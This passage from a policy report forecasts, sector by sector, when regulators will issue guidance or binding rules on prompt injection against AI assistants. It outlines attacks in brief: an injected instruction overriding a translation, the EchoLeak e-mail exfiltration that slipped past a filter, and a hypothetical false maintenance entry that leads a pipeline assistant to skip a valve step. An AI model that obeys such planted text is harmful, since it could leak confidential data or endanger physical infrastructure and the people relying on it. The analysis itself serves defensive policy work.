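The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked the inquiry to scrutiny of security incidents that the public had not known about. On October 14 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

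| Action | Legal basis | About attacks through language? |
|---|---|---|
| California's suit against OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | No, about agents that acted without an attacker |
| State coalition's demand to OpenAI | A request for transparency | No, same incident |
| FTC investigation | Consumer protection | Not specifically, but its demands may bring in documents about them |

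The FTC's inquiry is therefore the most likely of the three to involve prompt injection. If a company advertised an assistant as safe with confidential documents when its own tests had shown that planted text could extract them, the agency could treat the advertisement as deceptive without needing a rule about prompt injection. But the offence would be the false claim, so a company that told customers about the weakness would have much less to fear, even though the weakness remained.

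### Existing law or explicit rules

The regulators in the DRCF think existing law applies to AI agents, at least in the markets they oversee. The NRC's assessment and its working group's dislike of a new rulemaking suggest a similar view for reactors. California and the FTC are also relying on existing law, though they have not argued for it as a general policy.

Speed is the best argument on this side. California sued within four months of the break-in, while ordinary rulemaking tends to take years. General wording also still applies when technology changes. A rule written in 2023 might have required filters for suspicious phrases, which turned out to be among the weakest defences. The NRC group also had a fair point that good requirements are hard to write for equipment that hardly any plant uses yet.

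The European Parliament and the Council of national ministers chose explicit rules, writing security duties for AI models into the AI Act. The British government has moved partway toward explicit rules with its amendment. The case for such rules is that they apply before anything goes wrong and let companies know what officials expect. A consumer protection suit comes afterwards and usually depends on what the company told people. Boone reports that OpenAI, though it objects to being sued, also wants "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". A company facing a suit has reason to prefer a rule that also binds its competitors.

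Europe's experience shows that explicit rules do not guarantee certainty. The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but companies still do not have to comply with Article 15, and the standards meant to explain how to apply its general wording missed their deadline. A plant operator in France has little more guidance than one in Ohio on how to protect an AI assistant from a false maintenance entry.

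The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because few officials who prefer existing law want to do nothing. The NRC group rejected both rulemaking and the status quo, and the FDA is supplementing its existing statute with guidance and questions. Guidance is probably the right way to set controls, such as when to check an assistant's answer against an approved procedure, because officials can revise it as defences improve.

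However, guidance cannot settle every question of scope. The NRC could use it to explain when an assistant is "associated with" a safety function, because section 73.54 already contains those words. But Congress would have to change the law before the FDA could apply section 524B to an assistant that is not a medical device.

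## Forecast: which rules will come, and when

By about 2030, regulators in most American sectors will probably publish guidance that names prompt injection, but no sector has more than a one-in-five chance of a binding rule against it by then. For cars and medical devices, a recall may well come before a rule. These estimates rest on seven earlier cases and a good deal of judgement, so the steps are set out to let readers change the assumptions.

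A text counts as a binding rule here only if it has legal force in the sector and either names prompt injection or plainly describes it. An NRC announcement that section 73.54 already covers planted text would count as guidance.

### Starting the clock

In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore that request and write something else, and the model followed it. A day later Willison (2022) named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Regulators have since had four years and three months to respond.

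The fastest earlier cases, such as the grid's four-month response, no longer help because a response that quick is now impossible. Five of the seven sectors still had no permanent rule after four years and three months. Over the next 30 or so years of waiting, added up across those five, three got a rule. That is one rule for every ten years of waiting, or roughly a 10% chance each year. At that rate, the chance of a rule by the end of 2030 is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

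| Assumption | Chance each year | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts in September 2022 | 10% | 19% | 34% | 61% |
| Clock starts in June 2025 | 7% | 13% | 24% | 46% |
| Clock starts in September 2022, and earlier cases count from January 2003 | 4.5% | 9% | 17% | 34% |

The second row starts with the disclosure of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how an attacker could extract data with a single e-mail that got past Microsoft's filter for such attacks. This is arguably a fairer starting point than Goodside's demonstration, which showed only that he could spoil a translation.

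The earlier delays mostly run from an attack on the sector's own equipment, such as a car or an insulin pump, but nobody had planted text in a power station in 2022. The third row therefore counts every earlier sector from the worm at Davis-Besse in January 2003, which makes the comparison fairer because Goodside's trick was also only a general warning.

A starting rate of 7% a year lies between the extremes. Using it means assuming that the chance stays the same from year to year, which is crude for a technology that changes this quickly, so the dates after about 2035 deserve little confidence.

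### Adjusting the rate

All three rules that came after the fourth year were in sectors where a regulator licenses plants or approves products (nuclear power, European cars and medical devices). American cars and pipelines, which need no such approval, got no rules after that point. The forecast therefore multiplies the rate by 1.5 where a regulator can withhold approval. The raw figures would support a higher multiplier, but three rules are limited evidence. For American cars and drinking water the multiplier is 0.5. For the grid and pipelines it is 1, because FERC and TSA cannot withhold approval but can order new requirements.

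The forecast includes a multiplier of 1.2 because standards bodies are already working on AI agents. The multiplier is not higher because agreed text does not always become a rule. The FAA and EASA received the same text, but only EASA turned it into a rule.

Where performance-based rules already exist, an agency can issue guidance explaining how the old wording applies to a new attack, which makes a new rule less necessary. The forecast for new rules therefore uses a multiplier of 0.6 for nuclear plants, medical devices, European cars and pipelines.

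The forecast multiplies the rate by 0.8 because officials cannot require a dependable fix until one exists. They can still limit what a model may do, just as TSA let pipeline companies restrict access to a computer they could not yet repair.

Many companies will buy their models from firms that the sector's regulator does not oversee. This lowers the forecast by another 10%. The adjustment is small because the regulator can still hold the plant or manufacturer responsible. In August, Johnson (2026) reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* on a proposal to make CISA the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. The designation would give AI companies access to federal services, but it would not give the NRC authority over them.

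Deregulation in the United States halves the rate until January 2029, when the next presidential term begins. While the NRC works on its security rule, it is giving low priority to orders, generic communications and other actions that might affect when the new requirements take effect (NRC, *Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). Those are the tools it would use to respond quickly to a new attack.

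The White House has become more active on AI security, but mainly through voluntary measures. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes President Trump's executive order of June 2 as a marked change from his largely hands-off approach. The order sets up a partnership in which the government, AI developers and infrastructure companies look for and repair software flaws. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that agencies had only 30 to 60 days for many of their tasks. But the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of models. Some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order does not prevent the NRC or the FDA from regulating the companies they already oversee.

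This forecast makes no adjustment for the small number of reported incidents. Few incidents are a good reason to expect delay, but the starting rate already reflects this because medical devices and European cars also had few or no known attacks before their rules. The count is also unreliable. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, and that the scope of the European duty to report is legally uncertain. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents at AI companies, but these involve models that misbehaved without an attacker.

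Postponing the AI Act does not affect the rate either, since the EU has already adopted the law. The postponement delays the first possible penalty by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for AI in products under other EU safety laws.

For American nuclear plants, the adjustments work out as follows.

| Step | Multiply by | Chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | – | 7% |
| The NRC can withhold approval | 1.5 | 10.5% |
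| Standards bodies are already at work | 1.2 | 12.6% |
| An existing rule makes a new one less necessary | 0.6 | 7.6% |
| There is no dependable fix to require | 0.8 | 6.0% |
| The NRC does not oversee model suppliers | 0.9 | 5.4% |
| Deregulation, until January 2029 | 0.5 | 2.7% |

An annual chance of 2.7% for two years and 5.4% for another two gives a 15% chance of a binding rule by the end of 2030. Without the adjustments, it would be about 25%. Most of the difference comes from the adjustment for deregulation.

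### Dates by sector

In each range in the next table, the first year is when the chance that the event has happened reaches 25%, and the second is when it reaches 50%. There is therefore an even chance that the event happens after the range ends or not at all. The dates for binding rules come from the calculation, while those for guidance and penalties are looser judgements.

| Sector | Guidance naming the attack | Binding rule | First penalty or recall | Chance of a binding rule by end of 2030 |
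|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | 2028–2030 | 2033–2040 | After 2040 | 15% |
| North American grid | 2027–2029 | 2032–2039 | 2035–after 2040 | 17% |
| US medical devices | 2027–2028 | 2033–2040 | 2029–2032 | 15% |
| US cars | 2028–2030 | 2037–after 2040 | 2029–2032 | 9% |
| European cars | 2028–2030 | 2032–2039 | 2030–2034 | 20% |
| US airliners | 2028–2031 | 2034–after 2040 | 2035–after 2040 | 13% |
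| US pipelines | 2028–2030 | 2035–after 2040 | After 2040 | 10% |
| US drinking water | 2028–2031 | 2037–after 2040 | After 2040 | 9% |
| EU high-risk AI, as in electricity supply | 2027–2028 | Adopted in 2024, applies from December 2027 | 2029–2031 | – |

In two earlier sectors, official guidance took more than four years and three months to arrive: about six years for medical devices, and six years and five months for American cars. The same delays after September 2022 would end in late 2028 and early 2029.

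**Nuclear plants.** The NRC will most likely revise RG 5.71 again to cover AI. The revision now under way is probably too early to do so, since the agency only began looking for a contractor to study AI's effect on the guide in May 2026. In a set of slides titled *Cybersecurity Enhancements*, the NRC's cybersecurity staff describe their work on AI risks as research.

If the contractor reports in late 2027, the date of the guidance depends on how fast the NRC then moves. The NRC published the first draft of its last revision of RG 5.71, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2018), in August 2018. It published a second draft in March 2022 and the final guide in February 2023, four and a half years after the first draft. At that pace, guidance on planted text would come in 2032. The NRC worked faster on the guide for new kinds of reactor. Drake (2026), of Sandia National Laboratories,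 dates that guide's first draft to March 2024, and the NRC was already proposing a revision 27 months later. The current revision of RG 5.71 could take less than seven months if it keeps to the timetable of the security rule. At that pace, guidance on planted text would come around mid-2028.

**The grid.** FERC would have to order a standard. The new standards for data centres show how fast the industry can write one, but Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, notes that after the October ballot they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. Their scope is also easy to define, since they apply to computing sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Nobody has a comparable number for how well an assistant must resist planted text. Guidance should come sooner. *CISA’s AI Guidance to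 Power Plants* (Wills) already explains CISA's voluntary principles to plant operators.

**Cars and medical devices.** In the United States, a recall is more likely than a new rule in both sectors. The Jeep recall came five years and two months after the first demonstrated attack on a car, and the pacemaker recall came about nine years after the first demonstrated attack on a defibrillator. The same delays, counted from September 2022, would end in November 2027 and in 2031. NHTSA could treat an assistant that obeys a roadside sign as a safety defect without any rule on AI. The FDA will also keep asking manufacturers questions during its reviews, and it may refuse a device on these grounds long before the public hears of a case.

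European governments can add an example of planted text to the list of threats in Regulation 155, which is much easier than writing a new regulation. But they gain little by hurrying, because manufacturers must already consider "any other relevant risk".

**Airliners.** The FAA would probably write a special condition for the first design that puts a language model near essential systems. The estimate is multiplied by a further 0.5 because a manufacturer has to propose such a design first.

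**Pipelines and water.** TSA could add a sentence about AI to its pipeline directives when it next renews them, without waiting for its permanent rule. The federal government will probably give drinking water utilities advice rather than rules. Even if Congress passed one of the two water bills, the first standards would more likely cover default passwords than language models.

### No serious physical incident before 2030

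There is perhaps an 80% chance that prompt injection causes no serious physical incident before 2030. This is a judgement based on how rarely companies have so far let language models affect dangerous equipment, and it could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low. Without such an incident, the chance of a binding rule by the end of 2030, averaged across American sectors, falls from about 13% to about 10%.

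The next few years would then be quiet in the United States. The NRC would issue its lighter security rule in January 2027, and companies would have 180 days, until July, to comply. FDA and grid guidance would probably follow in 2028 or 2029, and nuclear guidance around 2030. The gap between Goodside's demonstration and the nuclear guidance would then be about as long as the gap between the FDA's first security guidance and its most detailed one.

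Europe would supply most of the binding law. Duties under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act begin to apply in December 2027, and the first penalty might come around 2030. American companies that sell in Europe would have to meet those requirements anyway, so they could be less opposed to similar rules at home. This effect may be limited, because companies can keep selling noncompliant products outside Europe, as Porsche did with the petrol Macan in the United States.

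The most likely surprise is a public demonstration of an attack. If researchers made a popular car brake by holding up a sign, and a newspaper published the video, a recall could follow within days, as it did with the Jeep.

### A serious incident in 2027

Suppose on June 1, 2027 an attacker's false maintenance entry leads an assistant in a pipeline control room to leave out a valve step. The line ruptures, and the East Coast runs short of fuel for a week. The chance of something this serious in any sector in 2027 is about 5%. If TSA then moved as fast as it did after the Colonial attack, the dates would be as follows.

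| Step | Time after Colonial | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| First emergency directive | 20 days | June 21, 2027 |
| Directive with fixed measures | 2 months | August 2027 |
| Rewritten directive with required outcomes | 1 year 2 months | August 2028 |
| Proposed permanent rule | 3 years 6 months | December 2030 |
| Permanent rule still not final | 5 years 1 month | July 2032 |

TSA would have about a 75% chance of issuing a binding order within six months. The August directive might well require filters for suspicious phrases, because officials in a hurry tend to require products that are already on the market. Operators would then spend a year explaining why the filters don't work. The revised directive would be more useful if it required an independent check of the assistant's advice.

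The effects would reach other sectors more slowly. If FERC ordered a grid standard by December 2027, and NERC and FERC took as long as they did with the standards on suppliers and internal monitoring, FERC would approve it in the spring of 2030. The chance of a binding grid rule by the end of 2030 would rise from 17% to about 40%. For nuclear plants, the chance would rise from 15% to about 30%, because the NRC issued its first order within six months of earlier attacks that did not involve computers.

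The result would be very different if the attacker chose a water utility, because EPA has no emergency power like TSA's. EPA would need an act of Congress, and a ruptured water main in one town might not be enough to prompt one. IAPP's *AI risks are here* describes a panel of regulators and researchers discussing which shocks would force governments to act on AI. They considered infrastructure failures, AI-enabled cyberattacks and harm to children, so even a serious plant accident would have to compete for politicians' attention.

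### Other forecasts

No published forecast appears to cover prompt injection sector by sector. The nearest are on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. One question there, *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models* (2023), had 55 forecasters in late 2025, and their combined prediction was an 87% chance of such a law before 2030. That implies a chance of almost 40% a year, about four times the highest starting rate in this report's forecast.

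The two forecasts cover different kinds of rules. A law that made AI companies protect their models from thieves would presumably satisfy the Metaculus question, but it would not require a power station to protect its assistant from a false maintenance entry. The Metaculus figure should be compared with the chance that at least one of the seven American sectors gets a binding rule by the end of 2030. That chance would be 61% if the sectors were independent and 17% if they were perfectly correlated. About 40% is reasonable, given that most of their regulators answer to the same President and Congress. The Metaculus figure still looks high, because the United States took 14 years to pass a law on medical devices.

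Another Metaculus forecast is closer to the historical rate. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 35% chance that the United States would mandate safety checks for AI models by law, regulation or executive order before January 20, 2029 (Metaculus, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025). That is about 12% a year. Both forecasts predate the June executive order and the break-in at Hugging Face, which affect the odds in opposite ways.

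Failure First, a small independent project, has tried to measure how long governments take to respond. Its *Every Industry Has Done This* (2026) counts from September 2022 and finds that no law in force by March 2026 specifically required protection against prompt injection before a system goes into use. Its *How long does it take for a government to respond* puts the median delay for AI failures at about 67 months. Counted from September 2022, that delay would end in April 2028.

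That date is probably too early for a binding rule in most sectors. The project's comparisons with other industries are also shaky. It says regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX four and a half months after the second crash, but they did so within days of that crash, four and a half months after the first. Failure First (2026) itself says the measure needs further validation.

### Signs to watch

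Some events would justify changing these estimates at once.

| Sign | When to look | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| FERC orders a standard on AI systems | By mid-2028 | Binding grid rule by end of 2030 rises from 17% to about 80% |
| TSA mentions language models in a renewed pipeline directive | Each year | Pipelines get a binding rule immediately |
| The NRC's contractor finds that advisory assistants can be critical digital assets | 2027 or 2028 | Nuclear guidance becomes likely by 2029 |
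| Researchers redirect a car already on sale, on a public road | Any time | A recall within a year becomes about 50% likely |
| Somebody builds a model that reliably separates instructions from data | Any time | Binding nuclear rule by end of 2030 rises from 15% to 19% |
| The next President keeps the present policy on deregulation | January 2029 | Binding nuclear rule by end of 2030 falls from 15% to 10% |
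| The EU postpones the AI Act's high-risk duties again | Before December 2027 | First EU penalty moves back by the length of the delay |

A dependable fix would raise the chance of a rule by giving officials something definite to require, but companies might adopt the fix so quickly that nobody saw a need for a rule.

The forecast should also change if there is no news, though more slowly. If no American regulator has adopted a binding rule by the end of 2028, the forecast dates for nuclear plants become about a year later. A regulator that had not published guidance by then would be slower than the FDA was with medical devices, and its 7% starting rate would begin to look too high.
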